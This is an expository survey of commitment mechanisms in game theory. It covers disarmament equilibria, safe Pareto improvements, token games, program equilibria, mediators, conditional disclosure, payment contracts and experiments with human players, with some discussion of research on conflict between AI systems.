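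For a simplified board with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues construct equilibria in which everyone disbands all their units in the same year. If anyone cheats, the others jointly seize that player's supply centres. Disbanding earlier gives everyone more points, but any year works except two years before the last, when a cheat can seize enough undefended centres before the others have time to retaliate. These are Nash equilibria, and the proof does not require that the players would want to carry out the punishment.

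Time to respond is also central to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which combines re-arming with imperfect observation. Two countries agree to pause the development of advanced AI, but either might secretly resume it. Monitoring is costly and must catch a violation early enough for the other country to respond. Gan finds that an agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As in Deng and Conitzer's models, the outcome without cooperation remains an equilibrium.

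In Gan's model, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme could advance faster the longer the pause lasts. In the worked example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. Cheating becomes harder to deter, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs too much. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate how long a real agreement would last. In this model, an agreement can fail even if both sides have complied with it. That cannot happen in Deng and Conitzer's model, because a resource that a player has given up never returns.

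## Giving up actions when nobody can predict how the game will be played

The theorems on disarmament show how players can reach a chosen outcome, but they don't help players who disagree about what would happen if they made no commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone can predict mutual defection, so an agreement to cooperate clearly benefits both sides. In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve expects a payoff of 4 and would refuse a binding agreement for both to swerve, which would give each driver 3. If both drivers expect to win, no agreement on a single outcome can satisfy them, because no outcome gives both 4. Even a driver who expects to lose has a reason to claim otherwise during the negotiation.

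A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. It is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have played. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the concept for players who send representatives to play for them. The players can't predict what the representatives will do, but together they can change the instructions, by ruling out some actions or by telling the representatives to value outcomes differently. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies the same idea to anyone who has to choose between sets of rules for other people to play under.

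### A safe deletion

Suppose two companies, Row and Column, must each choose standard A or standard B for a joint product. Row prefers A and Column prefers B, but both do badly if they choose differently. Row can also copy Column's trade secrets or refrain, and Column can guard them or be open. The payoffs, but not the story, come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, except that one of Row's payoffs is lowered from 3 to 2.

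| | Column guards, A | Column guards, B | Column is open, A | Column is open, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row copies, A | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Row copies, B | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Row refrains, A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Row refrains, B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 5 |

Whatever Column does, Row gets more by copying and choosing A than from either option without copying, so Row will copy. Column can foresee this and will guard its secrets, because being open would give it 0. That leaves the four outcomes in the top-left corner of the table. The companies may settle on A, settle on B, or fail to agree and get 1 each, and we can't predict which from the payoffs.

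Now suppose Row commits to never copying. Column gets 0 by guarding and at least 2 by being open, so it will be open. That leaves the four outcomes in the bottom-right corner, which are the earlier four with 1 added to every payoff. If the companies would have settled on A, they now get 5 and 3 instead of 4 and 2. If they would have failed to agree, they now get 2 each instead of 1.

This conclusion needs two assumptions:

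- Players never use a strictly dominated action, which is one that pays less than some other action whatever the others do. Removing such an action doesn't change how they play.
- Players play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if we can match their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game are those in the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

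The second assumption is more demanding. If Row felt that its concession entitled it to choose the standard, the companies might settle on A instead of B. The deletion would then harm Column, which would get 3 instead of 4. The assumption rules out any such effect of the game's history on how people play it.

Some improvements depend only on the first assumption. If every outcome that could follow a change is at least as good for everyone as every outcome that could have happened before, the change is safe however the players choose among the outcomes. For example, once both players delete Defect in the Extended Prisoner's Dilemma, Painful is dominated and only mutual cooperation remains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call such a change a simple safe improvement. They prove that, under the two assumptions, a change to a game is safe only if it is simple or if it produces a better game with the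 same structure, as Row's promise does.

### Promises that others can check after play

It is hard to verify that a representative values outcomes as the players agreed, because that requires examining its reasoning. So in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments whose violation can be detected from how the game is played. They argue that almost any kind of outside enforcement requires this property, since a court can't punish a violation that nobody can detect. Such commitments also let the original players play the game themselves.

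Disarmament is one commitment of this kind. A player can give up actions alone, as Row does, or several players can agree to give up actions together. In a joint agreement nobody has to go first, so the order in which actions are given up doesn't matter.

Checking whether a given deletion is safe can be difficult. A computer can quickly remove the dominated actions from both the original game and the game after the deletion, but then it must look for a way to match the actions that remain in the two games. If each player has 20 actions left, there are over 10³⁶ possible matchings. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the problem is as hard as graph isomorphism, which asks whether two networks of points and lines are identical apart from the names of the points. No known method solves graph isomorphism quickly in every case, though researchers commonly believe it is easier than the NP-complete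 problems.

The problem is this hard even when there are only two players and one of them deletes a single action. To prove this, Sauerberg and Oesterheld start from any two games, G and G′, and build a larger game around them. If Row keeps a certain action, removing dominated actions leaves G. If Row deletes it, G′ is left, with a small bonus for both players. The deletion is safe exactly when G and G′ are the same game with the actions renamed, so a fast test for safe deletions could also be used to check quickly whether two games are the same in this sense.

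Finding a safe deletion is NP-complete, even if only one of two players gives up actions. The proof, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld give in full in a longer version of the paper, uses a game in which Row is tempted to exploit Column and Column defends itself. Row must give up every tempting action, since the players would otherwise end up in part of the original game. But the game they then play can be larger than the original, so Row may have to delete more actions until what remains matches the original. This is hard because it requires finding a copy of one game inside another. If the number of deletions has a fixed limit, a computer can try every possibility, and finding a safe deletion is no harder than checking one.

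Checking a plan in Deng and Conitzer's model is easier, because it doesn't require comparing the structure of two games.

### Token games

In a token game, each player secretly writes down an action, and they all reveal their choices at the same time. The choices mean nothing in themselves, but the players have agreed beforehand what they will do in the real game after each combination of choices.

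Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a dispute between two countries over a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the whole passage, including the other's waters, or only the disputed part, and can do so by announcement or by sending its navy. If one country alone claims the whole passage, international outrage works in the other's favour. Announcing a claim to the disputed part therefore dominates both ways of claiming the whole passage, and four outcomes remain:

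| | Column announces | Column sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| Row announces | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Row sends navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country may expect to get 5, and no agreement on one outcome could give both of them more than 3.5. They can still agree to play this token game:

| | Column's token: announce | Column's token: navy |
|---|---|---|
| Row's token: announce | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| Row's token: navy | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

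Every payoff is 0.6 times the original, plus 2, so the two games have the same structure. If the countries play both the same way, neither can be worse off in the new game. The winner still gets 5, the loser gets 2 instead of 0, and a clash does much less harm.

The countries produce these payoffs by drawing lots in public. If the result is 5 for Row and 2 for Column, they play one of the dominated outcomes, in which both claim the whole passage, one with its navy and the other by announcement. The country that uses its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1. Row gets the navy role with probability 2/3 and Column gets it with probability 1/3, so Row averages 5 and Column averages 2. If the tokens clash, the countries toss a coin to choose between a real naval clash and two announcements, which gives each an average of −4.

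These guarantees apply only to average payoffs. A country that wins the token game still has a one in three chance of ending up with −1. Players can avoid this risk by tying each token result to a single outcome, but then they can produce far fewer different payoffs.

The seaway game allows a safe improvement because its dominated actions give a larger total, 7, than any of the four likely outcomes. The game of Chicken used earlier has no such actions and allows no token game of this kind. When one driver wins, the payoffs are 4 and 1, and the drivers cannot raise one payoff without lowering the other. A safe improvement must therefore leave each driver's payoffs at 4 for winning and 1 for losing. If multiplying by one constant and adding another leaves two different numbers unchanged, it leaves every number unchanged, so the payoff from a crash must stay at 0. A milder crash would be better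 for both drivers if they drove as before, but it would also make them more willing to go straight.

Token games are easier to find than safe deletions. If the players can draw lots, a linear program can quickly check whether a suitable token game exists. If each result must lead to one definite outcome, another method is still fast for any fixed number of players.

### Acting on what a player would have done

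Sauerberg and Oesterheld's remaining kind of commitment depends on a player's default, which is what the player would have done without the commitment. In their original version of the two companies' payoffs, Row gets 3 instead of 2 when Row refrains and chooses A while Column is open and chooses B. With these payoffs, a promise by Row not to copy changes the structure of the game, because Row's two payoffs of 1 become 3 and 2. Row can instead commit to refrain and to choose the standard it would have chosen while copying. Only Column then has a choice left, and its payoffs have the same structure as before. If Column chooses as it would have without the commitment, both companies gain at least 1.

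This works only if Row can prove what its default was. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest this is possible if, for instance, everyone knows that a player intends to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. Finding a suitable rule for one player is NP-hard.

If all players can reveal their defaults, safe improvements are easy to find, and one exists whenever some likely outcome leaves room for a Pareto improvement. In Chicken, the drivers could agree that both will swerve whenever they would otherwise have crashed. But their defaults must not change in response to the agreement. If the drivers formed their plans after making the agreement, each would do best by planning to go straight, which would yield 4 if the other planned to swerve and 3 if the other also planned to go straight. Both would then always get 3, including a driver who would have won 4 without the agreement.

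### What the guarantee costs

A safe improvement has to improve on every likely outcome, so it is possible in fewer games than a better outcome in Deng and Conitzer's sense. It can also leave the players with much less than they could have had. If the two companies would have failed to agree on a standard, they still fail after Row's promise and get 2 each, whereas agreeing on A would have given them 5 and 3.

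Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, tested how much other forms of commitment would help. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, and looked for safe improvements in each. Letting players in token games also commit to pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common and the gains larger. The payoffs were independent random numbers, so the results are better evidence about which method is stronger than about how many real disputes it could help with.

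In the earlier game of Chicken, payments to an outsider can produce a safe improvement, though payments between the two drivers still cannot. The drivers play a token version of the game and agree that both will swerve in reality, whatever the tokens show. Beforehand, they sell a security that pays its owner their total gain from swerving instead of following the tokens. This is 6 after a token crash, 1 if one driver wins the token game and nothing if both tokens show a swerve. After a token crash, each driver gets 3 from swerving and pays 3 to the owner. Each is left with 0, as after a real crash, so the drivers have no new reason to go straight in the token game.

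The drivers gain the price of the security. If they play the mixed equilibrium, in which each token shows a swerve half the time, the security pays 2 on average. A buyer who paid that much would add 1 to each driver's payoff in every outcome, raising their expected payoffs from 2 to 3. The scheme assumes that the players can transfer payoffs like money, that the buyer can't influence the game, and that the players don't learn the price before they play, since they could infer from it how the buyer expects them to behave.

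Players may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. In the tests on random games, payments tended to make agreement harder, because they let one player take a larger share of the gain. The players then face part of the original bargaining problem again, but if they can't agree on an improvement, they can still play the original game.

### Open questions about conflict between AI systems

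The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, has made safe improvements a research priority. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that they can make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power and without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. One example is a surrogate goal, an additional goal that an AI system adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the system originally cared about. If the system gives in to both kinds of threat equally readily, a threatener loses nothing by switching, and a threat that is carried out does less damage. The Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016.

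A major open question is when each party would want to take part. All parties gain if they all adopt a safe improvement, but one of them might prefer to do something else. In the example of the two companies, Row could promise not to copy and also commit to standard A. Column would then do best to be open and choose A, giving Row 5 for certain. Oesterheld has described this as a gap in the justification for safe improvements, because showing that a strategy beats the default doesn't show that it beats every alternative.

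*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a partial answer for players who act through programs that can respond to each other's code. The programs make the same demands they otherwise would. If the demands clash, the programs propose less damaging outcomes and adopt one if their proposals match. Under certain conditions, each player prefers to use such a program. A question in the agenda is whether this still holds if one party commits first, or if the parties' beliefs differ from those assumed in the proof.

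Making conflict less harmful might also encourage parties to demand more, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. A party might therefore take part only if doing so doesn't change the other's demands. It might also require that those demands don't depend on what the other expects it to do. The agenda leaves open whether this stricter condition is necessary. If so, a system may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

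DiGiovanni also worries that people or AI systems could accidentally rule out safe improvements. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its goals without human approval. If a war had left nobody to give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes to collect such scenarios and test whether current models endorse commitments that would have this effect.

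One reader of the agenda asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work all this out for themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably would, but that an earlier mistake could already have removed the option. Another reader argued that agents who refuse unfair demands with the right probability, as Yudkowsky proposes, don't need safe improvements. DiGiovanni replied that such a policy deters only those who foresee it, and an opponent may have committed to a threat while expecting someone more compliant.

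Another commenter asked for concrete scenarios in which safe improvements would help if the research succeeded. The request is reasonable because the seaway dispute and the other worked examples are small games designed to contain a safe improvement, and random payoff tables can't show how often real negotiations resemble those games.

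## Commitments that depend on the other player's commitment

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, if one player gives up Defect first, the other can still defect against it. Row can avoid this danger with a conditional commitment, which binds it to cooperate if Column makes the same commitment and to defect if Column does not.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate this with a divorce settlement in which each side can hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and defects otherwise. Each side can also do without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, the results are as follows:

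| | Column hires a flexible lawyer | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row hires a flexible lawyer | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row cooperates | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column hires a flexible lawyer, Row gets 3 by hiring one too, 0 by cooperating without a lawyer and 1 by defecting without one. If Column hires no lawyer, Row's flexible lawyer defects, which is Row's best reply. Row therefore never does worse with a flexible lawyer than without one. The same is true of Column, so both hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium, and in it they cooperate even though they play the game only once.

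With the lawyers, a player no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator. Column's lawyer responds to Row's choice, so defecting lowers Row's payoff from 3 to 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because being the only one to hire a flexible lawyer doesn't change a player's payoff. A player who disarms alone, by contrast, can lose a lot.

### When commitments refer to each other

Conditional commitments can easily become circular. Suppose each player commits to do whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, so the commitments don't determine an outcome. If Row commits to match Column's action and Column commits to do the opposite of Row's, no outcome fits. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two retailers both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. They can't both keep this promise, because each price would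 have to be $50 below the other.

In 1971 the game theorist Nigel Howard tried to avoid such contradictions with a hierarchy of rules, each depending only on rules on the level below. Kalai and colleagues have a simpler solution, in which a commitment may depend on the other player's commitment device but not on the action that the device produces. A flexible lawyer needs to know only whom the other side has hired. The retailers could likewise promise to undercut the price printed in the other's advertisement, and both would then sell at $450.

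Cooperation between the players can be bad for everyone else. If all sellers promise to match their competitors' prices, none can win customers by undercutting the others. In some models, each seller then does best to charge what a monopolist would.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of commitment devices that lets the players reach any feasible payoffs that give each at least their security level. These include payoffs that require the players to coordinate their actions by drawing lots. The devices are voluntary, meaning each player can still play the original game without committing.

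In the proof, each player submits three things: a plan for drawing lots between outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as the draw. If the plans differ, both players use their fallback actions.

In the dilemma where a player gets 12 by defecting against a cooperator, both players might submit a plan under which Row alone defects if the draw is below 0.5, and Column alone defects otherwise. If Row submits 0.7 and Column 0.6, the draw is 0.3, the fractional part of their sum, so Row gets 12 and Column gets 0. On average each gets 6. As long as Column picks its number at random, every draw is equally likely whatever number Row picks, so Row can't influence the result. If Row submits a different plan, Column falls back to defecting, which leaves Row with at most 1.

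The theorem also allows very unequal outcomes. In the ordinary dilemma, the players could settle on a plan under which both cooperate 40 percent of the time and Row exploits Column the rest of the time. Row would average 3.6 and Column 1.2, which is still above Column's security level. The players may disagree about which plan to adopt, and similar disagreements motivate safe Pareto improvements. They must also submit exactly the same plan. Kalai and colleagues think this is unlikely without communication but fairly likely if the players can talk first, even though the talk is non-binding.

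### Programs that read each other

Computer programs are a natural way to implement such devices. In a model that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action or a mixed strategy. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program compares the two programs' texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces this idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because it defects. The programs avoid circularity because they can compare texts without running them.

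Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for payoffs that players can produce by randomizing independently. In the dilemma with the temptation of 12, this limits equal payoffs to 4.125, the same as in mixed disarmament. Kalai and colleagues explain that their players can reach 6 because they may randomize when choosing their devices, while Tennenholtz considers only players who choose a program without randomizing.

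Cooperation is fragile when it depends on comparing the programs' source code. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a program written in C++ would defect against one written in Python, even if both followed the same rule. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to the other program's behavior instead of its source code.

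One approach uses mathematical proof. FairBot, a program studied in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements. It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets a copy of itself, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The argument that they cooperate has three steps:

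1. Let P be the statement that the two copies cooperate. If there is a proof of P, both copies will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
2. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true."
3. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this statement can also prove P. The copies therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

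A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives up after checking all proofs up to a certain length. Earlier researchers showed that two copies of it still cooperate if the maximum length is large enough.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed another approach, which uses simulation. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually a simulated program cooperates immediately. The program that ran that simulation then cooperates too, and so on up the chain, so both players cooperate. Without the small chance of immediate cooperation, the simulations would never end.

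This method leaves the program slightly exploitable. A player who always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. With ε at 0.01, this is 1.03, still far below the 3 from mutual cooperation. Simulation is easy to implement and works even when the other program is hard to interpret. But according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), it can't reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, even with two players. With three players, each simulation may have to start two more, so the number of simulations can double at each level.

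Players who choose different programs can sometimes still cooperate. For example, the various proof-based programs cooperate with one another. But neither proof-based nor simulation-based programs are enough to establish Tennenholtz's full theorem for games with many players.

### When the code is hard to read

Many AI agents choose their actions with neural networks, whose millions of parameters another agent can't easily interpret. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which language models would interpret. They point out that no general method can verify the behaviour of every program. A language model can still judge a program when formal verification fails, but it may be wrong.

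Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their computer experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a simulated population where the more successful programs spread.

Even perfectly readable code is not enough if something other than that code controls the player's behaviour. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each robot may have read the other's program, but it also needs assurance that the program's output will determine which button the other robot presses.

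### Mediators

Players who can't read each other's commitments can instead use a mediator, a third party that follows a published plan and acts for the players who delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The payoffs are then the same as in the table with the flexible lawyers, with "delegates" in place of "hires a flexible lawyer". Delegating is never worse than acting directly, and both players delegating is an equilibrium.

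This mediator acts for the players who delegate to it, but it can't force anyone to delegate. A mediator that could only give advice would fail here, just as cheap talk does.

With more than two players, a mediator that acts for the players can also deter groups from leaving together, as Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025). Monderer and Tennenholtz studied the resulting stable outcomes in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009).

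The earlier example of three countries shows why it matters how the mediator responds to departures. Each country's weapons are worth 1 to their owner and −0.6 to each of the others. If the mediator responds only when a country leaves alone, two countries can leave together, use their weapons and get 0.4 each instead of the 0 they get by staying. If it responds to any departure by using the weapons of the countries that remain, the two get −0.2 each and do better to stay.

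A mediator reduces what the players have to understand about each other, but they must trust it to follow its plan.

### Disclosing information on conditions

So far, the players have known each other's payoffs. When they don't, they may fail to cooperate even if they can make binding agreements. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) study players who can also reveal private information conditionally.

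Their main example is a dispute over territory, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Row offers Column a share of territory worth 1 in total. If Column rejects the offer, they fight a war that reduces each one's payoff by 0.1. Column wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and only Column knows which. A strong Column therefore expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.3. If Row thinks there is less than a 60 percent chance that Column is strong, its best offer is 0.3. A strong Column rejects this, and the war leaves Row with 0.2 and Column with 0.6 on average.

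A strong Column would like to prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But suppose the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences that Row could profitably attack. Row would then raise its offer to 0.6 but also attack the weak point, leaving Column with less than it expects from war. Column therefore keeps the inspectors out, as in Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control.

Conditional disclosure can prevent this war. Row could commit to offer 0.65 if inspectors find Column strong and 0.3 if they find it weak. Row would also commit never to attack the weak point. Column could commit to admit the inspectors only if Row has made these commitments. If Column is strong, it would then get 0.65 instead of 0.6, and Row would get 0.35 instead of 0.2. Neither would lose anything if Column is weak.

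DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for players with these abilities. The players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them, whatever their private information, at least what they could get if the others disclosed nothing and punished them. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that with conditional commitments but no disclosure, the payoffs must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player can gain by acting as if their private information were different. The deal in the example is not incentive compatible, because a weak Column would claim to be strong to get 0.65.

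Players don't always need to make disclosure conditional. If Column could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, a strong Column would do so, and Row would infer from a refusal that Column was weak. Conditional disclosure is most useful when a player can't share reassuring information without also sharing dangerous information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could face this problem if one had to share its source code to prove something about itself.

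They also adapt the simulation method to show how programs could carry out such agreements. A shared random signal makes simulations at the same depth stop together, which limits the number of simulations when there are several players. Other players can exploit these programs slightly, and the programs sometimes punish a player who would have cooperated. The approach also requires that players can't fake what they disclose, and that Row's promise not to attack stays binding after Row learns where the weak point is.

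### Promises to pay

Players can also commit to pay each other. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2002, published in a journal in 2005), Jackson and Wilkie let players simultaneously announce binding payments that depend on everyone's actions. The players see all the promises and then play the game. Even with these promises, they often don't reach the best outcome for the group.

Jackson and Wilkie's example is a public project to which two people can each contribute at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3, so they face a prisoner's dilemma:

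| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Row withholds | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. If the other player contributes, withholding now yields 4 − 2 = 2, the same as contributing. If the other player withholds, contributing yields −1 + 2 = 1, which is better than the 0 from withholding. Both contributing is therefore an equilibrium once they have made these promises.

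But Row can gain by making a different promise. Suppose Column still promises to pay 2, while Row promises to pay Column 1.1 for every contribution that either of them makes. The payoffs become:

| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Row withholds | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row now prefers to withhold no matter what Column does, and Column's best reply is to contribute. Row gets 2.9 instead of 2. This works because Row has promised to pay Column even when Row contributes, which cancels part of the reward that Column offered and commits Row to withholding.

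Column has the same temptation. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could secure if nobody else could make promises. In this game it is 3 for each player, though they can only get arbitrarily close to it. With two players, any equilibrium without randomized promises must give each player at least their solo payoff. The solo payoffs add up to 6, but the largest total in this game is 4, so the only equilibria involve randomizing over promises, and they are all inefficient.

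This failure depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, the solo payoffs are also 3, so mutual cooperation passes the test. Both players can cooperate in an equilibrium in which each promises to pay the other 1 if they alone defect.

Promises of payment can even remove a bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, Row could promise to pay Column 3 if Row is aggressive and Column is friendly. Column would then do better to be friendly whatever Row did. Row would therefore be friendly too, and each would get 5 without Row having to pay anything.

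### Contracts that need everyone's consent

In Jackson and Wilkie's dilemma, unilateral promises fail because each player can change the incentives to suit themselves. The players can prevent this with a contract that takes effect only if both sign it. For example, the contract might require a player who withholds while the other contributes to pay the contributor 3. The player who withheld would then get 1 instead of 4, and the lone contributor would get 2 instead of −1. Contributing would be better whatever the other player did, so both would contribute and get 2 each. A player who refused to sign, or insisted on a more favourable contract that the other rejected, would get 0.

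Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that negotiated contracts lead to efficient outcomes with two players, but can fail to do so with three or more if players are free to stay out of the negotiations. Suppose that in the example of the three countries, each weapon costs each of the other countries 1.5 instead of 0.6. If one country refuses to negotiate, the other two still gain by disarming together, since each gives up 1 and avoids a loss of 1.5. The outsider then gets 1, instead of the 0 it would get if all three disarmed, so every country would like to be the one that stays out.

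Geffner and colleagues consider another way to protect players from harmful promises, which is to hold a vote after everyone has made their promises and let any player cancel them all. If Row made the exploitative promise above, Column would cancel the promises and both would withhold. Players with this power can reach any outcome that maximizes their total payoff and leaves everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. But Geffner and colleagues consider it unrealistic to let players annul each other's binding contracts.

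They propose making commitments in small steps instead. In each round, players can promise to pay one another or to destroy money, but only up to a limit. The next round begins only if everyone agrees. In the public project, suppose the limit is 0.5 per round, and in every round each player promises to destroy another 0.5 if they withhold while the other contributes. After four rounds, a lone withholder would get 4 − 2 = 2, which is no more than they would get by contributing, so both can contribute in equilibrium.

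If a player departs from this plan, the others end the process and withhold. This threat is credible because a promise of 0.5 is too small to stop mutual withholding from being an equilibrium. Row would need to promise Column more than 1 to exploit it. Geffner and colleagues compare their method with gradual disarmament, but their method still works when the players know which step is last. They can't sustain mutual contribution until they have made the last promise, so both have a reason to make it.

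They prove that such steps work from any non-degenerate equilibrium (roughly, one that small changes in the payoffs don't upset). The players can divide the largest possible total payoff in any way that gives each more than that equilibrium did. As with disarmament, players may still fail to agree on a division.

Payments can also compensate a player who would lose from the best outcome. In one of Geffner and colleagues' examples, each player gets 0 in equilibrium, but another outcome would give Row 10 and Column −3. Row can promise to pay Column 1 unit in each of six rounds, leaving Row with 4 and Column with 3. Disarmament alone could not make Column accept the 10, −3 outcome. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) extends this work to advice, where either the adviser or the recipient can promise payments that depend on the facts and the action taken.

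### Compared with disarmament

The dilemma with the temptation of 12 shows how much the methods differ in what they require and what they can achieve.

| Method | What the players need | Highest equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting actions | Proof that an action is gone for good | 1 |
| Lowering limits gradually | A way to verify limits on probabilities | 4.125 |
| Tennenholtz's programs | Readable programs that really control the players' actions | 4.125 |
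| Commitment devices with a joint lottery | Readable devices and a draw that neither player controls | 6 |
| A mediator that draws lots | Trust in the mediator | 6 |
| A payment contract that both sign | An enforcer who can observe their actions | 6 |

Conditional commitments can bring about cooperation in a single step and without an action like Painful. But players must either understand a rule that covers every response the other might make, or trust someone to enforce it. Disarmament requires much less verification. An inspector can confirm that a country has destroyed a missile without knowing how its government makes decisions, and no court has to enforce the commitment afterward.

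If two programs can't recognise each other as cooperative, both defect and the players get the same result as they would have without the programs. But when disarmament breaks down halfway, the player who has given up more can end up worse off than before it began. Conditional commitments are therefore safer when players can read them reliably, though a program that mistakes a defector for a cooperator exposes its owner to the same loss as disarming alone.

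## Experiments with people

People may not find a good equilibrium even when one has been proved to exist. In every disarmament game, for example, nobody disarming is also an equilibrium. Economists and psychologists have studied what people do in related games, where players can make binding promises of payment, raise contributions that they cannot take back, or build up weapons. These experiments test parts of Deng and Conitzer's protocol separately, since players did not take turns giving up their own actions in any of them.

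### Paying the other player to cooperate

In *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999), people played the following game, first unchanged and then with an added stage in which each player could make a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| Row defects | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

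Column gains 4 by defecting and Row gains 3, whatever the other player does. If Row offers Column 5 for cooperating and Column offers Row 4, each does better by cooperating, regardless of what the other does. Both then cooperate, and after the payments Row has 5 and Column has 8.

Cooperation rose from 26 percent to 50 percent when players could make offers, and reached about two-thirds by the end. Everyone played the version without offers first, so practice could explain some of the rise, though contributions in public goods experiments tend to fall from round to round.

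*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) compared separate groups of people who could and could not promise payments. The 144 participants were students, most of them with high grades, and each played 25 rounds with changing partners. Each of the three games had three sessions of 16 people, who could promise payments in two of the sessions but not in the third.

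| | Joint gain from mutual cooperation | Cooperation without promises | Cooperation with promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 40 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 40 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 20 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

These players had a harder task than Andreoni and Varian's, because suitable promises turned each dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that in Game 1 Row promises 12 and Column promises 16. The payoffs change as follows:

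| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 40, 52 → 44, 48 | 8, 60 → 24, 44 |
| Row defects | 52, 8 → 40, 20 | 28, 24 → 28, 24 |

Once the players have made these promises, each gains 4 by cooperating with a cooperator but loses 4 by cooperating with a defector, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

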